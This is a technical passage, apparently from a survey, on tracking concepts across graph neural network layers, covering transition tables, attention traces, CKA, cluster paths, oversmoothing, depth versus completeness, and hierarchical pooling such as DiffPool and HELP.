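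### Two neighbours, then two stars

Magister and Liò give an example from STARS, using a pure CGC with two layers. One first-layer concept consists of nodes with exactly two neighbours. A second-layer concept highlights the same nodes in one of the graphs, and the drawings now show that these nodes all attach to the same two stars. The code changed between the layers, so linking the two concepts depends on seeing the same nodes in both sets of drawings, which amounts to making a transition table by eye for a handful of nodes.

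The example is weaker evidence than it looks that the concept grows between layers, because Magister and Liò draw the neighbourhood within one step of each node for layer 1 and within two steps for layer 2. The second drawing would have shown the stars even if the grouping had stayed the same.

The first layer may also encode more than its drawing shows, because the structural weights depend on how many neighbours each neighbour has. With constant features and weights of 1, the structural part of the sum for a node with two neighbours is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 if each neighbour also has two neighbours. If each has eleven, as the centre of a star might, the sum is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6, or about 0.67. So the layer could distinguish nodes beside star centres from other nodes with two neighbours before the stars appear in any drawing.

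The phrase "the same two stars" is also more specific than the network can represent, because the second layer can encode how many neighbours the adjacent nodes have but not which stars they belong to. Similar nodes beside two equally large stars in another graph would get the same code. All three drawings of the second concept come from a single graph, and Magister and Liò call the concept rare and fine-grained. The full table would show whether all the nodes in the second-layer concept came from the "two neighbours" concept, and which concepts the other nodes with two neighbours were assigned to.

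### One bottom node in BA-Shapes

A transition table shows that a node's concept changed but not what changed it. To examine the cause, Magister and Liò trace how the second layer of a pure CGC computes the concept of one bottom node of a house in BA-Shapes. The node's two neighbours in the same house get attention scores of 0.48 and 0.34, and its third neighbour, in the base graph, gets 0.18. They conclude that the network correctly attends to the concepts that identify the house.

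However, these three neighbours share a single code, so the scores cannot reflect a difference between their concepts as the codes define them. Attention uses the continuous concept vectors, and a ratio of 0.48 to 0.18 means that the scores before the softmax differ by $\ln(0.48/0.18) \approx 0.98$. All of that difference comes from values that the codes omit, so treating the codes as the network's concepts leaves the unequal attention unexplained.

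The attention scores also have little effect on the result. In this layer $\gamma$ is 0.10, so each neighbour's weight is 90 percent structure and 10 percent attention. If the other bottom node has two neighbours, the middle node three and the base node eleven, their GCN weights are 0.29, 0.25 and 0.14, so the two house nodes already get more weight than the base node. Attention adds less than 0.05 to any neighbour's weight, and giving all three neighbours equal attention would change no weight by more than about 0.015. Magister and Liò warn that with such a low $\gamma$ the scores may be poorly calibrated.

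A CGC uses the same kind of attention as the original GAT. Before the softmax, the score is $\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(a_1^\top q_i + a_2^\top q_j)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two halves of the learned vector $a$. The first term is the same for all of node $i$'s neighbours, and LeakyReLU preserves order, so the neighbours' ranking depends only on $a_2^\top q_j$. These three neighbours would have the same ranking for any other node connected to them, whether it was a bottom node or part of the base graph. Magister and Liò chose this static attention because a single ranking of all nodes is easier to interpret, but it cannot express that a neighbour matters for one concept and not for another.

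Two other traces fit the known structure better. For the top node of a house in BA-Community, the two middle nodes get attention scores of 0.55 and 0.45. The node attached to the base graph gets the lower score, and the two nodes' codes differ in the last digit. For the centre of a grid in BA-Grid, all four neighbours have the same code and get equal attention, and $\gamma$ is 0.56. The formula gives equal vectors equal scores, so the second trace confirms the grid's symmetry more than it reveals anything about attention.

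### Is attention an explanation?

These traces touch on a dispute, which began in research on language, over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. As Magister and Liò recount, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights often don't correlate with gradient-based importance scores, and that quite different weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the answer depends on the test. One can, for instance, replace the learned weights with uniform ones and check whether the model gets worse, or train the model several times and compare the weights. Bai and colleagues added in 2021 that attention weights encode more than importance. For GNNs, *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions.

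Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that much of the problem lies in how researchers use the weights. Researchers usually average an edge's attention over the layers, but a message that enters in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and each scales it again. Shin and colleagues therefore follow every path by which an edge can influence the node in question, multiply the weights along each path and add up the products.

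In their example, node 40 is a neighbour of node 27 in a two-layer GAT. The edge from 40 to 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The second-layer edge contributes 0.25 directly. The first-layer edge affects the output only through node 27's second-layer self-loop, which also has a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The total is 0.475, while the average of the two edge weights is 0.575. The difference matters most for edges whose large early weights shrink on the way to the output. These totals were more faithful to the models than averages were, both on GATs and on GATv2, a variant whose ranking of neighbours can differ from node to node.

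Ying and colleagues object that an edge has the same attention weight whichever prediction one wants to explain. The method also answers this objection, because the products depend on the node at the end of the paths. For the bottom node in BA-Shapes, one would have to multiply the mixed weights, including the structural 90 percent, through the two layers that follow. The softmax between layers would make the products approximate.

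The uniform replacement in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test seems the most useful part of this debate for following concepts. A researcher could give all neighbours equal attention in one layer, rerun the network and record which nodes change concept. Few nodes are likely to change when $\gamma$ is 0.10, but at 0.56 the test could show whether attention to concepts has any effect.

### Comparing whole layers

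Measures of similarity between layers avoid clustering altogether. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the embeddings of the same nodes at two layers, one node per row, after subtracting the average from each column. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. As *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025) notes, it doesn't change if one rotates either space or scales it evenly, so it needs no matching of coordinates. CKA became popular because Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that it identifies corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*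 (2021), several older measures had failed at this.

CKA can't distinguish splitting from merging because it gives the same value whichever layer comes first. If each concept in the invented table becomes a coordinate that is 1 for its members and 0 for all other nodes, CKA between the two layers is 0.62. Reversing the layers gives 0.62 again, although most of the splitting is now merging. CKA also doesn't show which nodes moved, and large differences among base nodes can outweigh a small change that affects every house.

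*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 such measures on graph, language and image networks, including GCNs and GATs. CKA ranked first for language but eleventh for graphs. One test checked whether a measure gives lower similarity scores to layers that are further apart. On a GraphSAGE network (another message-passing design) trained on the Flickr dataset, CKA scored 0.89 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and PWCCA scored 1.00. But PWCCA scored 0.43 at telling apart networks that relied on different features, while CKA scored 1.00. A measure that orders the layers correctly may therefore miss differences in what they represent.

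The layer test assumes that distant layers are less alike than nearby ones. This is reasonable for most networks, but a GNN can lose a distinction in layer 2 and restore it in layer 3. A measure that correctly rated layers 1 and 3 as similar would then score worse on the test.

CKA also has technical weaknesses. When embeddings have many more coordinates than there are samples, the standard version approaches 1 even for unrelated random data, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, though a corrected version exists. This bias should matter little for BA-Shapes, with 700 nodes and 10 hidden units, but it could matter for pooled vectors from a few dozen graphs. More awkwardly, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that Davari and colleagues could change the embeddings to produce CKA values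 chosen in advance while hardly affecting what the network did.

For graphs, Klabunde and colleagues favour measures based on neighbours in the embedding space. The Jaccard measure lists the nodes closest to a given node at each of two layers, then divides the number of nodes on both lists by the number on at least one. If a node keeps six of its ten closest nodes, the lists contain 14 different nodes and the score is 6/14, or 0.43. Researchers usually average these scores, but the separate values show which nodes' neighbours changed. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) examines image networks in a similar way and finds that an image's neighbours belong to mixed classes in the early layers and mostly to its own class by the last.

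Plots are a less reliable way to follow concepts between layers. A two-dimensional projection of each layer shows clusters forming, but separate projections have different axes, so a group that moves from the left of one plot to the right of the next may not have moved relative to any other group. Two groups that overlap in a plot may also be far apart in a dimension that the projection dropped. Colouring each node by its concept in the previous layer makes the plots easier to compare and shows the same information as a transition table, without the counts.

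### Borrowing from image networks

Most methods for following concepts through several layers come from image recognition. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) clusters the activations at each chosen layer and describes an image by its sequence of cluster numbers, such as 2 → 5 → 1. A node's concept trajectory is the same kind of sequence. The numbers don't need to be matched across layers, because the paths of different images are compared only by their cluster numbers at the same layer.

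The idea was tested on a network that had learned a shortcut. Most cat pictures in its training set had a red patch and most dog pictures a blue one, and accuracy fell from 96.5 to 54 percent when the colours were random. Of 4,578 images on the path 0 → 1 → 1 → 1, all but two had a blue patch. Nearly all those on 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 had a red one, and those on 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 had a mixture of colours. The last number alone distinguishes these three paths, but the earlier numbers show that the mixed group shared its clusters with the red group until the final layer.

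Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measure how well a classifier can predict the network's own answer from the path, whereas concept completeness uses the true label. On a task with five hair colours, the classifier predicted the network's answer 90 percent of the time. They describe their paths as correlations, not causes. The number of possible paths also grows quickly. Four layers with ten clusters each allow 10,000 paths, far more than the 700 nodes in BA-Shapes.

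*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) builds a "concept transition matrix" from correlations rather than counts of transitions. It starts from a list of concepts, such as "vertical stroke" and "digit 7", and scores how strongly each filter in an image network relates to each concept on every image. For two filters in neighbouring layers, it then computes the rank correlation between every pair of concepts across images, drops the signs and scales each row to add up to one. The scaling hides how strong the correlations were, so 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 become "probabilities" of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, as do 0.09, 0.03 and 0.03. Because the signs are dropped, a concept that disappears whenever another appears also counts as flowing into it. Mu and colleagues reduce the scaling problem by keeping only each filter's most active concepts.

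They found more pathways that run both up and down their hierarchy of concepts than pathways that run in only one direction, and suggest that simple and complex concepts influence each other. But correlation has no direction, so two-way pathways could appear without such influence. Their pruning tests give more direct evidence of what the network uses. On handwritten digits, removing about 30 percent of connections along concept pathways reduced accuracy to around 50 percent, the level of guessing, whereas accuracy was still about 60 percent after they removed nearly 95 percent of the other connections. The result was less clear on animal pictures, where pruning the concept pathways did not cause the steepest decline in accuracy.

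Mu and colleagues multiply the matrices of successive layers to describe longer paths. This assumes that a node's next concept depends only on its current one, an assumption that can also fail when the matrices contain node counts. In the invented example, suppose that the 30 nodes that reached Q from A go on to a concept S, while the four from B go to T. Multiplying the matrices predicts that about 3.5 of A's nodes reach T, but none do. The two groups had the same label at Q, but their embeddings still differed. Storing each node's whole trajectory avoids this error.

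In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) come closest to showing that one concept contributes to another. They cluster image segments separately at each layer and extend TCAV to pairs of layers. For examples of a later concept, they use gradients to check whether a small step in the direction of an earlier concept would bring the later activation closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the link is the share of examples for which it would. In one network trained to recognise tow trucks, "wheel" and "asphalt" contributed to "wheel on the road". Suppressing a discovered concept reduced accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction, and concepts with stronger links along their paths to a class tended to produce higher scores for that class. The second check averages over whole paths, so it doesn't confirm any single link.

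All of these methods except the whole-layer measures assign each image or segment definite labels or scores for named concepts. In *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*, Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026) instead look for archetypes, extreme examples whose mixtures approximate all the others, and compare them from layer to layer. A gradual change would then appear as shifting proportions rather than a sudden change of label.

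Published uses of these methods on GNNs seem to be rare, apart from the traces by Magister and Liò and the exact rules that Müller and colleagues extract. Cluster paths would transfer almost unchanged, with nodes in place of images. The other methods need an adjustment, because a node's next concept depends on its neighbours' current concepts as well as its own. A table of each node's own concepts would show that the "two neighbours" group in STARS splits, but not that the stars next to some of its members caused the split. A second table could count, for each concept at layer $l+1$, the layer-$l$ concepts of its members' neighbours. One could then test the links this table suggests with the gradients of Kowal and colleagues, by nudging a neighbour's embedding towards one of those concepts and checking whether the node moves closer to its new one.

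## Do later layers hold better concepts than earlier ones?

A transition table shows how nodes regroup from one layer to the next, but not whether the new groups are better concepts. Researchers usually extract concepts from the last message-passing layer because they expect to find the best ones there. Magister and colleagues tested this assumption by applying GCExplainer to every layer of their networks, and later studies used other networks and scores. The answer depends on whether a good concept is one that predicts the label or one that a person can describe. It also depends on whether a study compares the layers of one network or networks of different depths. For example, a ten-layer network may train badly even if the third layer of a three-layer network holds good concepts.

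### Completeness in ordinary networks

Magister and colleagues report these scores for k-means clusters, where completeness is the accuracy of predicting the label from the concepts alone:

| Dataset | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.612 | 0.752 | 0.964 | – | 0.964 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.949 | – | 0.938 |
| BA-Grid | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

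The linear layer turns the final embeddings into class scores and passes no messages. The paper's training details list only three message-passing layers for BA-Grid, but its results have five entries, so the fifth is assumed to be the linear layer in the table.

On all three datasets, the last message-passing layer has the highest score, though the linear layer ties with it on BA-Shapes. The first-layer score on BA-Shapes is below 0.657, the highest score possible for clusters that only separate houses from the base graph. By layer 3, the clusters also separate most of the roles within a house. The small differences on Tree-Cycles are weaker evidence, because with about 175 test nodes, the drop from 0.841 to 0.807 amounts to six nodes and the drop at the linear layer to two.

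As on BA-Community, a low score may reflect the clustering rather than missing information. In a BA-Shapes house attached to the base graph by one middle node, with no random edges, one GCN layer with weights of 1 gives the top node 0.880, the bottom node nearer the attachment 0.925 and the other bottom node 0.955. The roles already differ, but only slightly. A base node with 40 neighbours, each of which has ten neighbours, gets about 1.91. K-means therefore reduces its total error more by splitting the base nodes than by separating the roles.

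BA-Grid is direct evidence of this problem. When Magister and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, before clustering, the first-layer score rose from 0.810 to 0.990. PCA can't add information, so the first layer must already have separated grids from the base graph almost completely. But on BA-Shapes, no combination of clustering and dimensionality reduction scored above 0.701 in the first layer. The later layers of that network did improve the concepts, at least by making the differences between roles large enough for clustering to find.

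### More layers on Tree-Cycles

On Tree-Cycles, later layers can add information that the first layer lacks, because of how a GCN weights neighbours. Suppose all features are 1 and a node and its neighbours all have the same degree $d$. The layer then sums $d$ terms of $1/d$, which is always 1. A ring node with two ordinary ring neighbours therefore gets the same embedding as a node deep inside the tree, although the first has two neighbours and the second has three. After $k$ layers, the number of neighbours still has no effect on a node's embedding if all nodes within $k$ steps have the same number.

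In a six-node ring joined to the tree by a single edge, three nodes meet this condition after one layer, one node after two layers and none after three. In the tree, 124 of the 511 nodes meet it after one layer and 56 after two. With 60 rings, a classifier would have to give 180 ring nodes and up to 124 tree nodes the same answer after layer 1, which limits completeness to about 0.86. The limit rises to about 0.94 after layer 2, and after layer 3 this source of confusion disappears. The tree counts ignore the attached rings, which make some tree nodes distinguishable earlier, so the true limits for the first two layers are somewhat higher.

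The irregularity at the attaching edge distinguishes the ring nodes from the inner tree, and its effect travels one step further around the ring in each layer. The improvement with depth therefore doesn't require the network to recognise rings.

These limits also show that the dip in layer 2 isn't inevitable. Colour refinement only splits groups, so the limit could never fall from one layer to the next if the clusters matched the refinement colours. A fall means the embeddings have lost a distinction or the clustering has failed to recover one. In layer 2 of the Tree-Cycles network, hierarchical clustering scored 0.926 and k-means scored 0.807, so the embeddings still held much of the information that k-means missed.

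Completeness on test nodes can also fall if a layer splits the nodes into very small groups, because the test set may then contain groups that were absent from the training data. Such groups are unlikely with ten k-means clusters but possible with methods that allow hundreds of codes.

### Recognisable concepts and pure drawings

Besides completeness, Magister and colleagues counted how many of the eight expected BA-Shapes concepts appeared in each layer's clusters. K-means on the unprocessed embeddings recovered 3, 2, 4, 5 and 3 of them in successive layers. After t-SNE, a technique that spreads out nearby points for plotting, the counts were 5, 5, 5, 6 and 4. They concede that the t-SNE result contradicts their assumption that clustering improves in later layers, though the other techniques support that assumption.

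A cluster can show an expected concept even if some of its nodes don't fit that concept. The first-layer t-SNE clusters contained five of the expected concepts, but their completeness was only 0.613. People judge a cluster by the few nodes nearest its centre, whereas completeness depends on all its nodes.

Concept purity, which measures how alike the drawings in a cluster are, tends to be better in earlier layers. On BA-Shapes, the average k-means score (0 is best) was 2.25 in layer 1, 0 in layers 2 and 3, 3.5 in layer 4 and 5.4 in layer 5. On Tree-Cycles, the purest clusters came from layer 2, which had the lowest completeness. Because purity depends on so few drawings, Magister and colleagues rightly give completeness more weight. The layers may not correspond exactly across measures, because the BA-Shapes results list five layers for purity and recovered concepts but four for completeness.

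On Reddit-Binary, with k-means on the unprocessed embeddings, the four message-passing layers had completeness scores of 0.924, 0.969, 0.949 and 0.952, while the four pooling layers scored 0.375, 0.429, 0.429 and 0.500. These scores don't support the accompanying text, in which Magister and colleagues write that pooling layers generally seem to yield more complete concepts than message-passing layers. Their statement fits some of the scores after dimensionality reduction better.

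The pooling scores may come from only a few graphs, since values such as 0.375 and 0.429 match 3 correct answers out of 8 and 3 out of 7. The scores are too unreliable to show that pooling destroys concepts. Among the message-passing layers, the second scored highest and the differences after it were small, so this dataset gives little reason to prefer the last layer.

### Completeness in networks built from concepts

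The Concept Graph Convolution (CGC) produces a code for every node in every layer, so Magister and Liò could measure completeness without clustering. The scores below are percentages for the last layer:

| Dataset | CGC | Pure CGC | Change from first layer to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 96.7 | 84.6 | Rises |
| BA-Community | 67.2 | 74.2 | Rises |
| BA-Grid | 99.4 | 100.0 | Rises |
| Tree-Cycles | 92.3 | 95.7 | Rises |
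| Tree-Grid | 93.9 | 96.9 | Rises |
| STARS | 98.5 | 98.2 | High from the start |
| Mutagenicity | 71.7 | 71.5 | Flat or slightly lower |
| Reddit-Binary | 84.5 | 80.9 | Flat or slightly lower |

Magister and Liò take the rise on the node tasks as evidence that the larger receptive field matters. That is plausible for BA-Shapes, where the pure CGC reached about 78 percent in its second layer and 84.6 percent in its fourth. But a rise could also mean that the codes began to include information that was already present in the continuous concept values.

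Magister and Liò suggest that scores stay flat on the two real-world datasets because the networks already have the right number of layers, or because they need wider layers to represent finer concepts. On Mutagenicity, the GCN and GAT in the same experiments had final-layer scores of 72.5 and 71.4 percent, and all four architectures scored within about a point of one another. Müller and colleagues' atom-counting decision tree reached 71 percent. The training and test sets may differ, but the similar scores suggest a less favourable explanation, that the extracted concepts predict the label little better than a list of atoms does. If so, the first layer could reach this level by preserving the atom types, and completeness could rise only if later layers encoded useful structure.

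### The NO₂ group that disappears

A concept can also be easier to find in a middle layer than in the last one. In a three-layer CGC trained on Mutagenicity, Magister and Liò found a second-layer concept that picks out the NO₂ group. They did not find the group in the third layer's concepts and suggest that the larger receptive field obscured such a small structure.

Two layers are enough to cover the group from any of its atoms, because the nitrogen atom is next to both oxygen atoms and the oxygen atoms are two steps apart. A third layer adds only atoms outside the group, such as more of the attached carbon ring.

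This extra information could make the concept disappear in three ways. The layer might merge NO₂ atoms with other atoms and lose the distinction between them. It might keep that distinction but split the NO₂ atoms into several concepts according to the rest of the molecule. Or the concept might survive but become harder to recognise, because Magister and Liò draw three steps around each atom in layer 3 and only two in layer 2. A transition table for the NO₂ atoms would show whether they were merged or split, and drawing the same number of steps for both layers would test whether the concept had only become harder to recognise.

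Not every clear concept from a middle layer is useful for prediction. Another second-layer concept in the Mutagenicity network marked a recurring substructure found in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules.

### Neurons that become harder to describe

Xuanyuan and colleagues found the opposite trend when they matched neurons to logical formulas. They trained networks with ten message-passing layers on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary. In results from three networks per dataset, the neurons' average formula score fell from earlier to later layers. The last layer typically scored lower than the last layer of their shallower networks. The ten-layer networks were also less accurate, and Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that oversmoothing may have caused both problems.

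The limited list of basic properties is another possible explanation. For MUTAG, the furthest-reaching property on the list is how many neighbours a node's neighbours have. A neuron in layer 6 can respond to a pattern that extends up to six steps from a node, and no formula built from this list could fully describe such a pattern. The average score would therefore fall with depth even if every neuron detected a clear pattern.

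Xuanyuan and colleagues also measured a neuron's importance by how differently it affects the class scores, averaged over all graphs. In their shallower networks, the most important neurons had formula scores of around 0.5, in the middle of the range. Neurons with better formulas tended to be associated with more accurate predictions on MUTAG, but the association was only slight on Reddit-Binary.

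### Oversmoothing

Repeated averaging makes node embeddings more alike, which is why deep networks can oversmooth. The free-standing house shows the effect if one applies the GCN step again and again with weights of 1 and no nonlinear function:

| Layers | Top | Middle | Bottom | Bottom minus top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.911 | 1.077 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.926 | 1.077 | 0.948 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.931 | 1.079 | 0.943 | 0.012 |
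| 10 | 0.937 | 1.082 | 0.937 | 0.0002 |

The values approach a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{d}$. The middle nodes stay apart because they have more neighbours, but the difference between top and bottom nodes shrinks by almost half in each layer. It never reaches zero, so a sensitive probe could still detect it long after k-means had merged the two roles. Trained weights can enlarge small differences again, which is why real networks don't all oversmooth at the same depth.

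Magister and Liò trained CGC networks with increasing numbers of layers on BA-Shapes to see how depth affects concepts. Accuracy was highest with five layers, and both accuracy and completeness declined beyond that. Completeness was highest with three layers and also varied less between training runs at that depth, while accuracy was only about 0.5 percentage points below its peak. They conclude that a shallower network may offer the best compromise.

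The experiment doesn't establish that oversmoothing caused the decline. The early layers of the deeper networks also had lower completeness than those of shallower ones, although their nodes had been through no more rounds of averaging. Magister and Liò attribute this to weaker training updates in the early layers. The repeated softmax in a CGC can also weaken those updates, so ordinary GCNs might behave differently. Measuring how similar the embeddings become in each layer would help distinguish oversmoothing from poor training.

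The best depth may even vary within a single graph. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that classifies particle signals in a neutrino detector. An algorithm draws the edges in its graphs, leaving some regions dense and others sparse. Voetberg and colleagues point out that nodes in dense regions can be oversmoothed, while nodes in sparse regions may gather too little information from their surroundings. The network performed as well as before when they limited each node's neighbours, for example to 12. This suggests that many edges in the dense regions were redundant, but it doesn't show whether any nodes had been oversmoothed.

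### Accuracy and semantic coherence

In *Towards Semantic Understanding of GNN Layers Embedding with Functional Semantic Activation Mapping*, Raj and Mileo (2026) argue that adding layers can improve accuracy while making a network's representations less meaningful. They trained separate GCNs with one to four layers of 32 neurons each on citation, co-authorship and shopping data. Their method, FSAM, builds a graph of neurons for each layer. It links two neurons if their activations rank the input nodes in similar orders, and a clustering algorithm finds communities of linked neurons.

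FSAM also measures how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with each predicted class. According to an earlier version of the paper, the "concepts" in this method are the output classes, so it doesn't search for motifs or other patterns. If two classes activate many of the same neurons, Raj and Mileo consider them similar in the network's representation.

| Layers | Amazon Photos: accuracy | Correlation | Coauthor CS: accuracy | Correlation | Amazon Computers: accuracy | Correlation |
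|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.681 | 0.98 | 0.589 | 0.89 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.650 | 0.97 | 0.756 | 0.91 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.752 | 0.96 | 0.819 | 0.88 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.780 | 0.95 | 0.834 | 0.86 | 0.917 |

Raj and Mileo explain the correlation in more than one way, but in most places they relate the similarity of two classes to the number of mistakes involving them, and treat a higher correlation as a sign that the classes overlap more. But a correlation doesn't measure the amount of overlap. Suppose three pairs of classes overlap by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and cause 10, 20 and 30 mistakes. The correlation is 1, and it remains 1 if every overlap doubles and the mistakes stay the same. The rising correlations may show only that mistakes became more concentrated among similar classes.

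Raj and Mileo also interpret the two-layer network for Amazon Computers inconsistently. It has higher accuracy than the one-layer network but lower correlation. They first take this as evidence that the classes remain well separated, then cite the same drop in correlation as a possible case of correct answers for the wrong reasons. Their claim that accuracy and coherence diverge depends heavily on such cases.

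Inconsistencies in the reported figures raise further doubts. On Amazon Photos, the four-layer network has the lowest accuracy but also the fewest mistakes (406, compared with 452 for one layer), which is impossible if both were measured on the same test nodes. On Amazon Computers, the four-layer network's accuracy is 89 percent in the text but 86 percent in the table of results.

The communities for Coauthor CS, where the classes are research fields, are better evidence that depth blurs distinctions. With one layer, machine learning shares a community with data mining, language processing and artificial intelligence. With two layers, human-computer interaction joins them, and with three, theory does too. With four layers, one community covers eight fields, including robotics and programming languages. Mistakes also rise with each added layer, from 1,318 to 1,542, so accuracy and coherence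 decline together on this dataset. This fits oversmoothing but doesn't support the claim that accuracy and coherence diverge.

### Training time

A layer's concepts also change during training, and both studies that examined this found that accuracy and interpretability don't always change together. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained networks for between 1 and 400 epochs, or passes through the training data, and scored the neurons in the last layer. On MUTAG, networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs were equally accurate, but one had neurons that were much easier to describe. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 epochs with little loss of interpretability. After that, interpretability dropped sharply and accuracy barely changed.

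Magister and Liò tracked the completeness of each layer while training a CGC on Tree-Cycles. Completeness rose for about 1,500 epochs, then collapsed in the first layer but stayed stable in the others, while accuracy continued to increase. At around epoch 4,000, accuracy and completeness in the last layer fell suddenly, while completeness in the first layer jumped. Training was steadier with the pure CGC, but its first layer also had low completeness.

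Magister and Liò recommend using a version of the network from before epoch 1,500, which is somewhat less accurate but has more informative first-layer concepts. The first layer may still have encoded useful information after the collapse, because the codes leave out much of what a CGC passes to the next layer.

The two studies disagree about the last layer. In one, its neurons became harder to describe, while in the other, its completeness stayed high along with accuracy. The datasets and architectures differ, but both results could hold even for a single network, because training rewards a last layer that predicts the label, whether or not a short formula can describe its neurons.

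### Why the scores disagree

The same difference explains much of the disagreement about depth. Completeness is high when groups of nodes match the labels, which gives later layers an advantage if the label depends on a motif several steps wide, as in BA-Shapes. Purity is high when small drawings look alike, and formula scores are high when a short description of a node's immediate surroundings is enough. Both favour the simple patterns that early layers encode.

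A ring in Tree-Cycles shows how a clear concept can get a low formula score. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 is active only at the ring node opposite the attaching edge. "Opposite the attachment" is easy to understand and identifies the node exactly. But the closest formula using properties like those on Xuanyuan and colleagues' list for MUTAG is "has two neighbours, neither of which has three neighbours". Three nodes of the ring satisfy it, so the overlap is one third. All of the neuron's activation falls on these nodes, so the second factor is 1 and the score is 0.33. A first-layer neuron that responds to every node with two neighbours would score 1.

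The evidence suggests that later layers hold better concepts for predicting labels on the synthetic node tasks, provided the network isn't so deep that it trains badly. The evidence that late concepts are harder to understand is weaker, because the scores would fall with depth even for clear concepts. A fairer test would extend the list of properties along with the receptive field, so that the formulas for layer $k$ could describe patterns up to $k$ steps away. But the number of possible formulas would grow quickly, and each neuron would have more chances to match one by accident.

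## Do concepts combine into a hierarchy?

A later layer can hold better concepts than an earlier one without building them from the earlier layer's concepts. The claim that a network's concepts form a hierarchy can mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

In one sense of "hierarchy", called nesting or refinement, every group in a later layer lies inside a single group from an earlier layer. For example, in the free-standing house, "two neighbours" splits into "top" and "bottom". Nesting can be tested with a transition table.

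Another is composition, where the network computes the concept for a larger pattern from concepts for its parts. The network might recognise a top node by finding two neighbours that the previous layer marked as middle nodes. To establish this, a researcher has to change the earlier concept and check that the later one changes too, or read the rule that connects them. Matching drawings isn't enough, because it can't show that the network computes one concept from the other.

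The last is abstraction, where a later concept covers patterns that look different but mean the same thing for the task, such as carbon chains of any length. The evidence is that earlier layers separate the patterns, a later layer groups them, and the network then treats them alike.

A later concept cannot be both nested within an earlier one and more general than it. If groups only split from one layer to the next, no later concept can cover more nodes than the one it came from. Composition requires neither nesting nor increasing generality, since a top node is not a kind of middle node.

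A wider receptive field does not establish any of the three. The drawings grow with the receptive field whether or not the groups are nested, as in the STARS example of Magister and Liò. The layer may also have access to the larger pattern without using the smaller one to recognise it. Finally, a larger drawing shows more detail, whereas abstraction leaves detail out.

### Merging nodes between layers

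Ordinary message passing keeps a separate vector for every node in every layer, so a ring or a house never becomes a unit of its own. Some architectures merge nodes between layers, which makes a hierarchy of parts easier to see. Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling*, introduced DiffPool, which several later designs build on. One GNN computes the node embeddings $Z$, and another computes a matrix $S$ whose rows give each node's share in each cluster. The clusters become the nodes of a smaller graph:

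$$X' = S^\top Z, \qquad A' = S^\top A S$$

$A$ holds the old graph's edges, $A'$ holds the new graph's edge weights, and $X'$ holds the new nodes' starting vectors. The next layers run on the smaller graph, and the process repeats until a single node remains. The user sets the maximum number of clusters in advance, for example at a quarter of the number of nodes.

Two extra training objectives shape the clusters. One pushes each node towards a single cluster. The other minimises the difference between $A$ and $SS^\top$, which discourages both separating neighbours and grouping nodes that have no edge between them. The second objective suits dense groups better than it suits many motifs. For example, a three-by-three grid has 36 pairs of nodes but 12 edges. Keeping the grid in one cluster conflicts with the objective on 24 pairs, compared with 12 if every node has its own cluster. Ying and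 colleagues observed that DiffPool tends to collapse densely connected subgraphs.

DiffPool also assigns nodes with the same embedding to the same cluster, however far apart they are. Ying and colleagues saw it group distant atoms in molecules. Like a concept, such a cluster represents a kind of atom rather than a part of the molecule.

### How HELP builds larger concepts

Jürß, Magister and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody Needs a Little HELP*, designed a pooling method that keeps kinds and parts separate. HELP, short for Hierarchical Explainable Latent Pooling, repeats these steps:

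1. Run a few message-passing layers.
2. Use k-means to cluster the node embeddings from a whole batch of graphs. Each cluster is a concept.
3. Within each graph, merge nodes that share a concept and are connected through other nodes with that concept. The new node's embedding is the average of theirs.
4. Keep an edge between two new nodes if any of their original nodes were neighbours.

Suppose the first clustering gives the six carbon atoms of a ring one concept and the three atoms of an attached NO₂ group another. HELP turns the ring into one node and the NO₂ group into another, with an edge between them. A second NO₂ group elsewhere on the ring becomes a separate node with the same concept as the first. But two fused rings become a single node because their carbon atoms are connected.

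Training can't adjust the clustering directly, because a node's move to another cluster is a sudden jump. Jürß and colleagues tried estimating the effect of such jumps from randomly perturbed embeddings, but this took 9.5 times as long and hardly changed the results. They conclude that useful clusters form during training even when nothing optimises them, although the extra time kept them from tuning the perturbation method thoroughly.

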